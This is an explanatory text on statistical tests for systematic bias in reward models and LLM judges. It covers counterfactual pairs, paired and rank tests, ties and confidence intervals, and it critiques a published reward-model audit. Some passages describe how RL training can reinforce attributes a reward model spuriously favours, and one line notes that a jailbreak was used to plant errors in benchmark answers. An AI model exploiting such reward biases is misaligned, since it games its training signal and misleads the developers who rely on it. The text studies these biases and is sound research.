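# Statistical testing for systematic bias in reward models and LLM judges across many datasets

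## Biased scores, biased verdicts and the logic of a test

Developers of language models often use other models to compare answers, because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to estimate the answer's quality. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two. Either can favour features that don't make an answer better, such as length, bold type or made-up quotations. Researchers use statistical tests to decide whether an apparent preference is real or an accident of the prompts they tried. This gets harder when they test many features, models and sets of prompts at once.

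### Why a small preference matters

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person or a language model picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and training adjusts the reward model so that its scores reproduce these choices as closely as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the answers' scores and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A score of 7 on one prompt therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with a score of 4 on another, so studies of bias compare answers to the same prompt.

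In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A slight but consistent preference in the scores therefore affects every update. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, however, mentions of these creatures also rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without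 the Nerdy prompt.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers also use reward models to pick the best of several sampled answers or to filter training data. A bias in the reward model then directly affects which answers or data are selected. Bias in LLM judges mostly harms evaluation. Researchers add up a judge's verdicts into win rates and rank models by them, so a judge that favors bullet points will raise the ranking of a model that uses them.

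Correcting for a bias that does not exist can also do harm, because remedies have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama model, its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell.

### Counterfactual pairs and two measures

An attribute is a feature of an answer that a researcher can describe in words and check for, yes or no. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without an attribute is not enough to show that a reward model favours it, because attributes tend to occur together. Long answers tend to be more complete, and answers with lists may come from stronger models, so a gap in average score could have several causes. Some attributes are also too rare in natural answers to allow a comparison.

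*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead uses counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to one prompt that are meant to differ only in the attribute under test. A second language model, the rewriter, produces them by making the smallest edit that adds or removes the attribute. In one example, the attribute is a brief quotation from a named official or agency with no citation. A user asks whether a newspaper, the *Continental Times*, published a correction to an election poll. The original answer is a single sentence declining to give information about specific newspaper articles. The rewriter keeps that sentence and adds another in which the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, declares the story false. Rewriters sometimes change more than the attribute.

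Given many such pairs, Wang and colleagues define one measure for reward models and another for judges. For a reward model r, with y₁ the answer that has attribute A and y₀ the answer that lacks it, the measure is the mean reward difference

R(A) = average of [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)],

taken over prompts x and over the pairs for each prompt. Its neutral value is 0. For a judge the measure is the win rate

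J(A) = average of J(x, y₁, y₀),

where J(x, y₁, y₀) is 1 if the judge prefers the answer with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the other. Its neutral value is 0.5. For the unsourced quotations, the reward model they studied (Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model) gave mean differences of between 1.10 and 1.29 points depending on the rewriter, and the judge's win rates ran from 0.08 to 0.18. The reward model liked the invented officials and the judge did not.

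R(A) is measured in the reward model's own units and reflects the size of each difference, whereas J(A) only counts wins. Because a few large values can determine the sign of a mean, R(A) can even indicate the opposite direction of bias from a count of wins. For example, if the attribute raises the score by 5 points in ten pairs and lowers it by 0.3 in the other ninety, R(A) is +0.23, although the reward model scores the answer without the attribute higher in ninety of the hundred pairs.

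### Three claims inside one word

Someone who calls a preference a bias usually claims that the model responds to the attribute, that the response is undesirable, and that it is systematic across a range of prompts. These claims need different evidence, and testing whether R(A) differs from zero provides evidence only about the first.

Wang and colleagues found that adding "Hope this helps!" to the end of answers to Python debugging questions raised the reward by about 0.9 points with all three of their rewriters, far more than chance could explain. The judge's win rate was 0.50 each time. So the reward model responds to the phrase, but the judge's verdicts don't show that this is a fault.

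To call a reward model's response to a feature undesirable, one needs a standard for what the scores should have been. Fein and colleagues held that length alone should make no difference to the score once correctness was fixed. They did not ask for indifference to length in general, since a longer answer can deserve its higher score. They tested reward models against this standard on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a rewriter can pad out the working. Lamparth and colleagues give a more formal version, calling a feature spurious if the true reward, averaged over answers that share a prompt and all their other features, does not depend on it. Applying this definition requires the true reward, which nobody has outside tasks with checkable answers, so investigators have to find a substitute.

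Whether a reward model systematically favours or penalises a feature depends on the prompts. The same Skywork model showed no preference for lists on a broad mixture of prompts (a mean difference of 0.02, give or take 0.14) but a strong one, 2.30 points, when users asked for how-to guides. Its scores also changed when responses had triple spaces between words, an effect Wang and colleagues found in answers to political questions and then measured on all twenty of their topics. The model favoured the extra spaces in thirteen topics, by up to 2.37 points for conspiracy theories, and penalised them in seven, by up to 3.68 points for workplace emails. The plain average of the twenty figures is about 0.07, which would suggest that triple spaces hardly affect the score, while the result for conspiracy theories alone would suggest a strong general preference for them.

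### Who decides what is undesirable

Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias only if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model prefers it and a frontier LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disprefers it. The judge stands in for human opinion, which would cost too much to collect for every candidate. They expected the choice of judge to matter little as long as it was capable and broadly aligned with human values, and they checked the surviving candidates by hand for attributes that people would not mind.

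The rule seems safe enough for triple spaces or invented officials. It is weaker where judges have preferences of their own. If a judge and a reward model both favor flattery, J(A) will come out above 0.5 and the rule will not count flattery as a bias, however much people dislike it. One reason to expect such shared preferences is that many reward models are trained on judges' verdicts. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a language model judging answers under a written set of principles. The fitted model gave positive weight to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, even though the principles explicitly discouraged it.

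Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, went to people directly. They made counterfactual pairs for five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. They then computed two quantities for every model. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the attribute. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from that of the human majority:

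Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|,

with mᵢ equal to 1 if the model prefers the altered answer in pair i and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ the same for the human majority. The neutral value of skew is whatever rate people show, which need not be one half. Models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, which looks like a severe bias until one learns that people chose it about as often; the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only some 15% of those pairs. Length was different: the reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%.

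Reward models can also be miscalibrated without being more skewed than people. On sycophancy, their skew was slightly below the human rate, yet they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs, because they scored the flattering answer higher in different pairs than people did. A miscalibration rate should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. For jargon, reward models chose the altered answer in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree about 49% of the time, so the reported miscalibration of over 50% means that the models' preferences on jargon carried essentially no information about people's.

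The LLM judges in the same study preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people, which is some reason to worry about using a judge as the standard. Those judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) are older than the one Wang and colleagues used. A newer judge may do better, but that needs checking against human votes.

Human votes are also an unreliable standard. The agreement figures that Bharadwaj and colleagues report work out to unanimous votes on 56 of 98 usable pairs for vagueness but only 14 of 89 for length. Three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time, so the annotators were unanimous on length less often than coin tosses would be, though the comparison is rough because they could also vote for a tie. Some of the models' apparent miscalibration on length must come from disagreement among the annotators.

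A test can also start from votes that people have already cast. *BiasReducer* (2026) took 1,000 pairs from a public collection of votes on chatbot answers, keeping only those in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other, had at least as much formatting, and lost. A reward model that picks the longer answer in such a pair contradicts the human vote. These pairs are useful for catching errors, but they are poorly suited to measuring how much length by itself moves the score, because the two answers also differ in content and the set excludes every pair in which the longer answer won.

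### What a test does

Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts with one counterfactual pair for each, and the reward differences have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation, which measures how much the differences vary from prompt to prompt, is five times the mean, so the attribute must have lowered the score on many prompts. The researcher wants to know whether another 100 prompts of the same kind would also give a positive mean.

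The null hypothesis, which the researcher tries to reject, is that the attribute makes no difference on average over all prompts of this kind, so R(A) = 0. Even if that were true, a sample of 100 prompts would rarely give a mean of exactly zero. The standard error estimates how far the sample mean typically falls from the true mean. For independent prompts, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, 1.5/√100 = 0.15. The observed mean is therefore 0.3/0.15 = 2.0 standard errors above zero, and this ratio is the t statistic.

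The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. For a t of 2.0, p is about 0.024. This doesn't mean there is a 2.4% chance that the reward model is indifferent to the attribute, because the calculation already assumes that it is indifferent on average. A researcher who had decided beforehand to reject the null hypothesis whenever p fell below 0.05 would reject it here, but one who had chosen the stricter threshold of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues used in their final evaluation, would not.

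That p-value is one-sided because it counts only results in the direction of a preference for the attribute. A two-sided test also counts equally large results in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to about 0.048. A one-sided test suits a claim whose direction was fixed before anyone saw the data, as with the rule R(A) > 0. A researcher who looks at the sign first and then runs the matching one-sided test has a real error rate of 10% at a nominal 5%. A one-sided test can also miss a bias in the opposite direction. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, scored wordy answers lower even when they were correct. A one-sided test for a preference for length would have missed the bias in the newer models.

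A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus about 1.98 standard errors, here from 0.002 to 0.598. If the researcher repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true R(A). This interval only just excludes zero, and the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from negligible to about twice the size observed.

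The test can still make two kinds of error. A false positive is a rejection of the null hypothesis when it is true, which happens one time in twenty at a threshold of 0.05. A false negative is a failure to detect a preference that exists. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size, and studies often have less power than researchers assume. If the true mean difference is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a one-sided test at 0.05 on 100 prompts detects the preference only about 63% of the time. Raising the power to 80% takes about 156 prompts, or about 620 if the true difference is half as large.

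## Testing a reward model: differences between scores

### Why the comparison stays within a prompt

The example at the end of the last section started from 100 reward differences, one per prompt, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A researcher could instead have treated the 100 scores with the attribute and the 100 without it as separate groups and compared their averages. The gap would still be 0.3, but its standard error would be much larger.

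Suppose the scores in each pile have a standard deviation of 5 points, because some prompts get high scores whatever the answer and others get low ones. If the researcher treats the piles as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is √(5²/100 + 5²/100), or about 0.71, and t is 0.42, compared with 2.0 for the differences within prompts. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 22 times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

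Let aᵢ be the amount prompt i contributes to both scores, for instance because it is easy to answer well, and let bᵢ be the attribute's effect on the score for that prompt. Apart from incidental effects of the edit, the response without the attribute scores aᵢ and the response with it scores aᵢ + bᵢ, so the difference is bᵢ. If an attribute adds two points on how-to guides and nothing elsewhere, the differences vary from prompt to prompt, and their standard deviation includes that variation.

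For some models, the score has no usable meaning until one subtracts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, but researchers can still derive an implicit reward from the result:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where π is the trained model's probability of writing answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the probability under the model before training, and β is a constant. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. Since it depends only on the prompt, it cancels when both answers share one, as Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, point out.

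### Four tests of the same differences

Researchers have four common ways to test a set of N reward differences, and all four assume that the differences from different prompts are independent. For example, suppose four prompts give differences of 0.1, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.9, and the researcher decided beforehand to test for a preference for the attribute.

The **paired t-test** uses the t statistic of the previous section, and its null hypothesis is that the mean difference is zero. In symbols,

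t = d̄ / (s/√N),

where d̄ is the mean of the differences and s their standard deviation. Here d̄ is 0.3, s is 0.47 and t is 1.28. Comparing this with the t distribution for N − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.15. This p-value is exact only if the differences follow a normal distribution. With a hundred or more prompts, the differences themselves can be far from normal, because the test then needs only their mean to vary in a roughly normal way from sample to sample. A few enormous differences can still spoil that.

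The **sign test** uses only the sign of each difference, not its size. Its null hypothesis is that a positive difference is as likely as a negative one. The researcher drops any zeros, counts the positives, and finds the probability of getting at least that many heads when tossing a fair coin once for each remaining difference. For three positives out of four, that probability is 5/16, or about 0.31. The test assumes that the differences are independent, but it doesn't require their distribution to have a particular shape.

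The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** uses the order of the differences by size, but not the sizes themselves. The researcher drops zeros, ranks the remaining differences by absolute value and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. The four differences have ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the positive ranks sum to 8 out of a possible 10. Under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric around zero, so each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference. Of the 16 possible patterns of signs, three give a sum of 8 or more, so p is 3/16, or 0.19. A small p-value can mean that the differences centre on something other than zero, or only that they are asymmetric.

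The **sign-flip permutation test** has the same null hypothesis of symmetry, but it uses the actual sizes of the differences. If the attribute makes no difference, swapping the labels "with" and "without" on any pair changes only the sign of that pair's difference. The researcher computes a statistic, such as the mean or t, then flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the flipped data give a statistic at least as large as the real one. With four prompts, the researcher can list all 16 sign patterns. Three of them give a mean of 0.3 or more, so p is again 0.19. In large samples the test behaves much like the t-test and works as a test of the mean even when the differences are not symmetric.

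### When the mean and the majority disagree

On well-behaved data the four tests usually lead to the same decision. Consider instead a reward model that gives the answer with the attribute 0.2 points more on 95 prompts and 6 points less on the other five. The differences add up to 19 − 30 = −11, so the mean is −0.11. The standard deviation is 1.36 and t is about −0.8. One-sided tests for a preference in favour of the attribute give these results:

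| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t | t = −0.81 | 0.79 |
| Sign-flip, using t | t = −0.81 | 0.81 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | positive ranks sum to 4,560 of 5,050 | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| Sign | 95 positives out of 100 | about 6 in 10²³ |

All of these tests worked correctly. The reward model prefers the attribute on nearly every prompt, but there is no evidence that it gives higher scores to responses with the attribute on average. Wilcoxon's test agrees with the sign test because ranking shrinks the five large losses. A loss thirty times the size of the typical gain gets only about twice its rank. In the sign-flip test, the signs of the five large differences almost entirely determine the total. Apart from rare cases, the total is −11 or lower only when at least four of the five are negative, which happens about 19% of the time.

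The mean is the better guide when the score is used for training, because reinforcement learning increases a language model's average reward. A model that added the attribute to every answer would lose 0.11 points per prompt on average, so training would not reinforce the habit. But a model that can recognise the five kinds of prompt on which the attribute lowers the score by 6 points can leave it out there and gain 0.2 points on all the others. *RATE* (2024), which presents a method for estimating average effects of this kind, cautions that their influence on a model trained on the reward is unclear. Algorithms that rescale the rewards for each prompt also reduce the weight of rare, large differences.

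When two answers differ only in the attribute, the reward model's choice depends only on the sign of the score difference, so it will pick the answer with the attribute 95 times in 100, whatever the mean difference. When the answers also differ in other ways, the size of the bonus matters too, because a bonus of 0.2 changes the choice only if the answers would otherwise score within 0.2 points of each other. Fein and colleagues similarly note that a correction that removes a bias from a statistic pooled over all prompts does not necessarily remove it when the reward model chooses among several answers to one prompt.

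The two measures often agree. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports both for a reward model's preference for answers containing the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote one answer with the keyword and one with similar content but without it. The answers with the keyword had a mean reward of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for those without, and scored higher in 76.9% of the pairs. In a sign test, that share is about 17 standard errors above one half. A t-test would need the standard deviation of the 1,000 differences, which can't be calculated from the two means, so anyone publishing a mean reward difference should also publish the standard deviation of the differences.

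### Units, and what the sigmoid does to them

A mean difference of 0.61 in one reward model is not directly comparable with a mean difference of 2.3 in another. The size of a point depends on the data, the length of training and other choices developers make for each model. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would make every mean difference ten times as large without changing which answer in any pair scores higher. Such rescaling does not affect the results of any of the four tests, because t divides the mean by a standard deviation in the same units and the other tests depend on signs, ranks or comparisons between values of t.

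The Bradley–Terry formula seems to offer a solution, because its sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference in score into a probability. In an example from Liu and colleagues about Schrödinger's cat, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct answer, 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer wrong answer. Counting wins would give the correct answer a full win over the copy and the longer answer a full win over the correct one. The sigmoid instead turns the first lead, 0.01, into a probability of 50.2% and the second, 0.18, into 54.5%.

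The sigmoid also compresses large differences. The first point of a lead adds 23 percentage points to the probability, while the sixth adds about 0.4. This compression can reverse the sign of an average. In the example of 95 small gains and five large losses, each gain of 0.2 becomes a probability of 55% and each loss of 6 becomes 0.2%. The average probability is 52.2%, slightly in favour of the attribute. Testing it against one half gives a t of +1.9, compared with −0.8 for the raw scores.

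This transformation does not make models comparable. If every score in the example were ten times as large, the gains would become probabilities of 88%, and the average would rise to 84% and t to about 17, even though the reward model would still rank every pair the same way. A test on the transformed scores therefore depends partly on how widely a model spreads its scores.

### Reward Auditor

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied a sign-flip test to 26 reward models in *Reward Auditor*. For pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, they defined a model's confidence as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the better answer and y_l the worse. They then changed the prompt or the answers in a way that should not affect which answer is better, and recomputed the confidence. ΔMᵢ is the confidence in pair i before the change minus the confidence after it, so a positive value means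 that the model's confidence in the better answer fell.

They computed the paired t statistic from the N differences, along with an effect size, d, which is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. To get a p-value, they randomly flipped the signs of the differences B times, counted the number of times, c, that t was at least as large as the observed value, and calculated (c + 1)/(B + 1). Adding one keeps the p-value above zero. The test is one-sided, for a fall in confidence. The stated alternative hypothesis is that the whole distribution of confidence shifts downwards, but t depends on the mean, which a few pairs can pull down.

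Unlike the mean reward difference R(A) of the previous section, this design detects a bias only when it widens or narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. As Zang and colleagues define it, the altered data contain new versions of both answers. If Markdown formatting adds two points to both, the model is clearly biased toward Markdown, but the gap, and therefore the model's confidence, does not change.

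The pairs came from RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues. For its Chat subset, they had GPT-4o answer questions, then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to insert factual errors into copies of the answers. Human annotators checked that the good answers were correct and that the errors were present. The other four subsets cover mathematics, code, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful requests that a model should refuse.

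Zang and colleagues applied ten perturbations to each subset, five that change the prompt and five that change the answers. For each perturbation, the table gives the number of models with a significant fall in confidence on Chat, counted from the stars in the paper's results, and the largest effect.

| Perturbation | What changes | Models with a significant fall (of 26) | Largest d |
|---|---|---|---|
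| Emphasis formats | quotation marks around the request | 2 | 0.31 |
| Punctuation habits | extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.25 |
| Irrelevant username | a random username after the prompt | 12 | 0.51 |
| Irrelevant web link | a random link after the prompt | 13 | 0.53 |
| Character noise | typing errors in the prompt | 11 | 0.39 |
| Length extension | longer, more detailed answers | 4 | 0.77 |
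| Structured presentation | answers in Markdown | 9 | 0.91 |
| Synonyms | key words replaced in the answers | 20 | 0.45 |
| Language conversion | answers translated | 22 | 0.74 |
| Structured language conversion | answers translated, expanded and formatted | 11 | 0.70 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that changing the answers is riskier than changing the prompt. The stars support this overall, with significant results in 66 of 130 tests for answers and 41 of 130 for prompts. But synonyms and plain translation account for 42 of the 66. The other three changes to answers produced significant falls in 31% of tests, almost the same rate as for prompts. The evidence is therefore strong for rewording and translation but much weaker for style in general.

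They also report that 21 of the 26 models fail on both kinds of change. But going by the stars that mark significance, 15 models have at least one significant fall of each kind, and 22 have at least one significant fall of any kind. The other four have none: Starling-RM-34B, tulu-2-dpo-13b and two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

A fall in confidence is a fault only if the change was harmless. One published example of length extension concerns a month that starts on a Monday. The original answer correctly gives the 23rd as a Tuesday, but the longer answer gives it as a Wednesday, so a reward model's confidence should fall. Zang and colleagues also describe synonyms and translation as altering the "semantic core" of an answer, which seems inconsistent with calling them changes of form.

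Differences in units also make it hard to compare the models. Most of the 26 are conventional reward models, which compute a score from the last layer of a language model. For DPO-trained models, the score is the implicit reward given above. For general language models acting as judges, Zang and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability of each verdict, so the sigmoid gives the share of probability on the right verdict. A confidence of 90% may not mean the same thing for all three types. In addition, a model that spreads its scores widely will have many confidences near 0 or 1, where even a large change in the scores barely changes the confidence.

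### Reading the stars

Zang and colleagues mark p-values below 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 with one, two and three stars. Some effects in their Chat results have stars although larger ones do not. For example, a d of 0.109 has a star in the row for Qwen3-8B, while a d of 0.192 has none in the row for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. Since t is the mean divided by s/√N and d is the mean divided by s,

t = d√N,

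so anyone who knows N can work back from a published effect size to an approximate p-value.

Liu and colleagues' table of statistics lists 129 pairs for Chat, although their text mentions 183. The audit evidently used 129, because the changes in accuracy that Zang and colleagues report for Chat are multiples of 1/129. With 129 pairs, a one-sided test is significant at the 5% level when t is above about 1.66, which corresponds to a d of 0.146. Fifteen effects above this threshold have no star, and two below it have one.

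Sample size cannot explain this, since every model faced the same 129 pairs. It does explain differences between subsets. The mathematics subset has 529 pairs, so an effect of 0.072 is enough for a star there, and one of 0.089 gets one. Zang and colleagues found reward models steadier on mathematics and code than on conversation. Out of 260 possible stars in each subset, mathematics has 28, code has 16 and Chat has 107. Mathematics and code have fewer stars even though they have more pairs than Chat, which makes small effects easier to detect. This makes the finding, one of the audit's main ones, more convincing.

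The correction for many tests explains most of the rest. Zang and colleagues used a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a more lenient threshold when many of the p-values in a group are small. An effect of 0.162 has a star for Llama3-8B-IDRM, which has seven significant results, but not for UltraRM-13b, which has four. Recomputing the p-values from t = d√129 and applying the ordinary procedure at 5% to each model's ten tests reproduces the exact pattern of stars in 25 of the 26 rows. A few cells lie very close to the threshold.

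The exception is Qwen3-8B, whose row contains both of the starred effects below 0.146. An effect of 0.109 gives a t of 1.24 and a p-value of about 0.11, which no correction could make significant. Four of the ten values in this row also match, to three decimals, the values for the same model on a different benchmark. The most likely explanation is a mistake in assembling the table. Other rows show similar repetition. For ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, eight of the ten effects on mathematics are identical across two benchmarks. These cells should not count as evidence until someone has rerun them.

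Zang and colleagues give two reasons to prefer sign flips to the ordinary t-test. First, they show that the differences in confidence are often far from normal, but this matters less with 129 pairs than with ten. Second, they compare p-values across models. The sign-flip test's p-values have rank correlations above 0.85 with Wilcoxon's for every perturbation, while the t-test's have correlations between −0.02 and 0.71. Non-normal data are unlikely to cause such a gap. The sign-flip test and the t-test use the same t statistic, and their p-values were 0.79 and 0.81 even in the extreme example of 95 gains and five large losses. Comparing a two-sided t-test with one-sided versions of the other two tests could cause the gap, because a large negative t gives a small p-value in a two-sided test and a large one in a one-sided test.

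They also present the close agreement between sign-flip tests based on the mean and on t as a sign of robustness, but the two tests must give the same p-value for the same set of flips. Flipping signs doesn't change the sum of the squared differences, so t rises whenever the mean rises.

### Shifts in the other direction

Zang and colleagues chose a one-sided test because they were looking for weaknesses, and they treat a rise in confidence as no risk. The test suits that purpose, but the absence of a star does not rule out a rise in confidence, which appears as a negative effect. Eight effects in the Chat results are below −0.174, the point at which an uncorrected two-sided test at 5% would reject the null hypothesis. The largest shift in the RM-Bench audit is also negative. On harmful requests, putting the answers into Markdown raised ArmoRM's confidence in the refusals by 1.89 standard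 deviations (t of about −32, with 284 pairs). The refusals were the right answers, but the reward model became more confident in them because of their formatting.

On a second safety benchmark, three effects for Llama3-8B-IDRM are negative (between −0.63 and −0.73), yet each has three stars. A one-sided test for a fall in confidence cannot give that result, so either the signs or the stars are wrong.

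The direction of a shift can also change with the data. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, longer answers produced an effect of −0.38 on RM-Bench's Chat subset and +0.42 on the chat subset of another benchmark, RewardBench. Markdown produced effects of −0.49 and +0.43 on the same two subsets. The one-sided test gives the model three stars for both length and Markdown on RewardBench, and none for either on RM-Bench. A two-sided test would have found strong effects on both benchmarks, in opposite directions.

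## Testing an LLM judge: verdicts, ties and order

For a counterfactual pair, a reward model returns two scores, whose difference can take any value. An LLM judge usually returns one of three verdicts: a win for the answer with the attribute, a loss, or a tie. Some judges grade each answer on a short scale, such as 1 to 5. A verdict can depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. It can also change when the researcher runs the same prompt again, because language models choose their words partly at random.

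### Counting wins

Suppose a researcher tests whether a judge prefers answers with a given attribute by showing the judge 20 pairs of answers, each pair on an unrelated prompt. The judge prefers the answer with the attribute in 12 pairs and the answer without it in 4, and calls the other 4 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the attribute's win rate is 14/20, or 0.70.

The **exact binomial test** is the sign test of the previous section applied to verdicts. The researcher drops the ties, and 12 wins in the remaining 16 verdicts give a one-sided p-value of 0.038.

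This test needs no normal approximation, but it is conservative in small samples because wins come in whole numbers. With 16 decided pairs and a threshold of 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis at 12 or more wins, so the actual false-positive rate is 3.8%. With 15 decided pairs, the cut-off is still 12 and the rate falls to 1.8%. A common adjustment, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 12 wins in 16 decided pairs, the mid-p value is 0.025.

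Wang and colleagues used a **t-test** on the values 0, 0.5 and 1, comparing their mean with 0.5. In the example, the mean is 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.41, t is 2.18 and the one-sided p-value is 0.021. Data with only three possible values are far from normally distributed but, as with scores, this matters little with a hundred or more prompts.

In large samples the two tests nearly coincide. Let W be the number of wins and L the number of losses. If the null hypothesis supplies the variance, the t statistic becomes

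(W − L)/√(W + L),

which is 8/4 = 2.0 here. The number of ties has cancelled out. The normal approximation to the binomial test gives the same expression, so a researcher who drops the ties and one who counts them as halves will usually reach the same decision.

### What to do with ties

The treatment of ties has a much larger effect on the estimated size of the preference. In the example of 12 wins, 4 losses and 4 ties, three treatments give these results:

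| Treatment of ties | Estimate | Test | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as half a win | 0.70 | t-test | 0.021 |
| Drop | 0.75 | exact binomial | 0.038 |
| Count as losses | 0.60 | exact binomial | 0.25 |

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as real indifference, and the estimate then describes all the pairs. Dropping ties restricts the estimate to pairs on which the judge has a preference. The two estimates can differ widely. If a judge calls 380 ties in 400 pairs and prefers the response with the attribute in 16 of the other 20, its win rate is 80% with ties dropped (one-sided binomial p = 0.006) but 51.5% with ties counted as half a win.

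Counting ties as losses is a mistake when testing whether the judge has a preference, because if an indifferent judge sometimes calls ties, responses with the attribute will win fewer than half their pairs. It makes sense only for a different question, such as whether the judge prefers the attribute in most pairs.

Researchers can also forbid ties. The judge must then choose even when it has no preference, and the order of the answers may determine its choice.

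However researchers treat ties, they should report wins, losses and ties separately. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 on 50 pairs, so it preferred the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. The score alone can't show whether this judge systematically prefers shorter answers, because the p-value also depends on the number of ties. With no ties, the longer answer would have won 22 times and the shorter 28, giving a two-sided p-value of about 0.48. With 44 ties, the split would have been 0 to 6, giving a p-value of 0.03.

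### Intervals for small samples

The simplest confidence interval for a win rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it fails badly when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If a judge prefers the attribute in all 20 of 20 pairs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues (ICML 2025) warn against using normal approximations like this one for small test sets.

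The **Wilson interval** asks which true win rates would make the observed one unsurprising. For an observed share p̂ in n decided pairs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval for the win rate runs from 84% to 100% for 20 wins in 20 pairs. For 12 wins in 16 pairs, it runs from 50.5% to 89.8%, whereas the simpler normal approximation gives 53.8% to 96.2%.

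Wilson's formula is for results with two outcomes, so it can't handle half-wins. The Bonett–Price interval can handle ties because it estimates the share of wins minus the share of losses among all pairs. It adds one to the wins, one to the losses and two to the number of pairs, then applies the simple formula. Halving the limits and adding 0.5 converts them to win rates. In the example, the interval is 0.51 to 0.85.

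*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares many such methods by simulation for samples of 15 to 100. It recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion, the Bonett–Price interval for a difference between two yes-or-no results on the same items, and a mid-p version of McNemar's test (explained below) for the p-value of that difference. The Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than a Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for paired results.

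Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data. For paired yes-or-no results, none of the bootstrap intervals he tested reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. In one demonstration, he drew sets of 20 items from 120 support tickets that a small language model had classified under eight prompts. The most common bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two prompts in 88% of draws instead of 95%, and a version corrected for bias and skewness did so in 82%.

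### Why order has to be balanced

Suppose a judge is indifferent to an attribute but picks whichever answer comes first 60% of the time. If the answer with the attribute is always first, the judge will prefer it in about 60 of 100 pairs. A one-sided binomial test on 60 of 100 gives a p-value of 0.028, even though the judge has no preference for the attribute.

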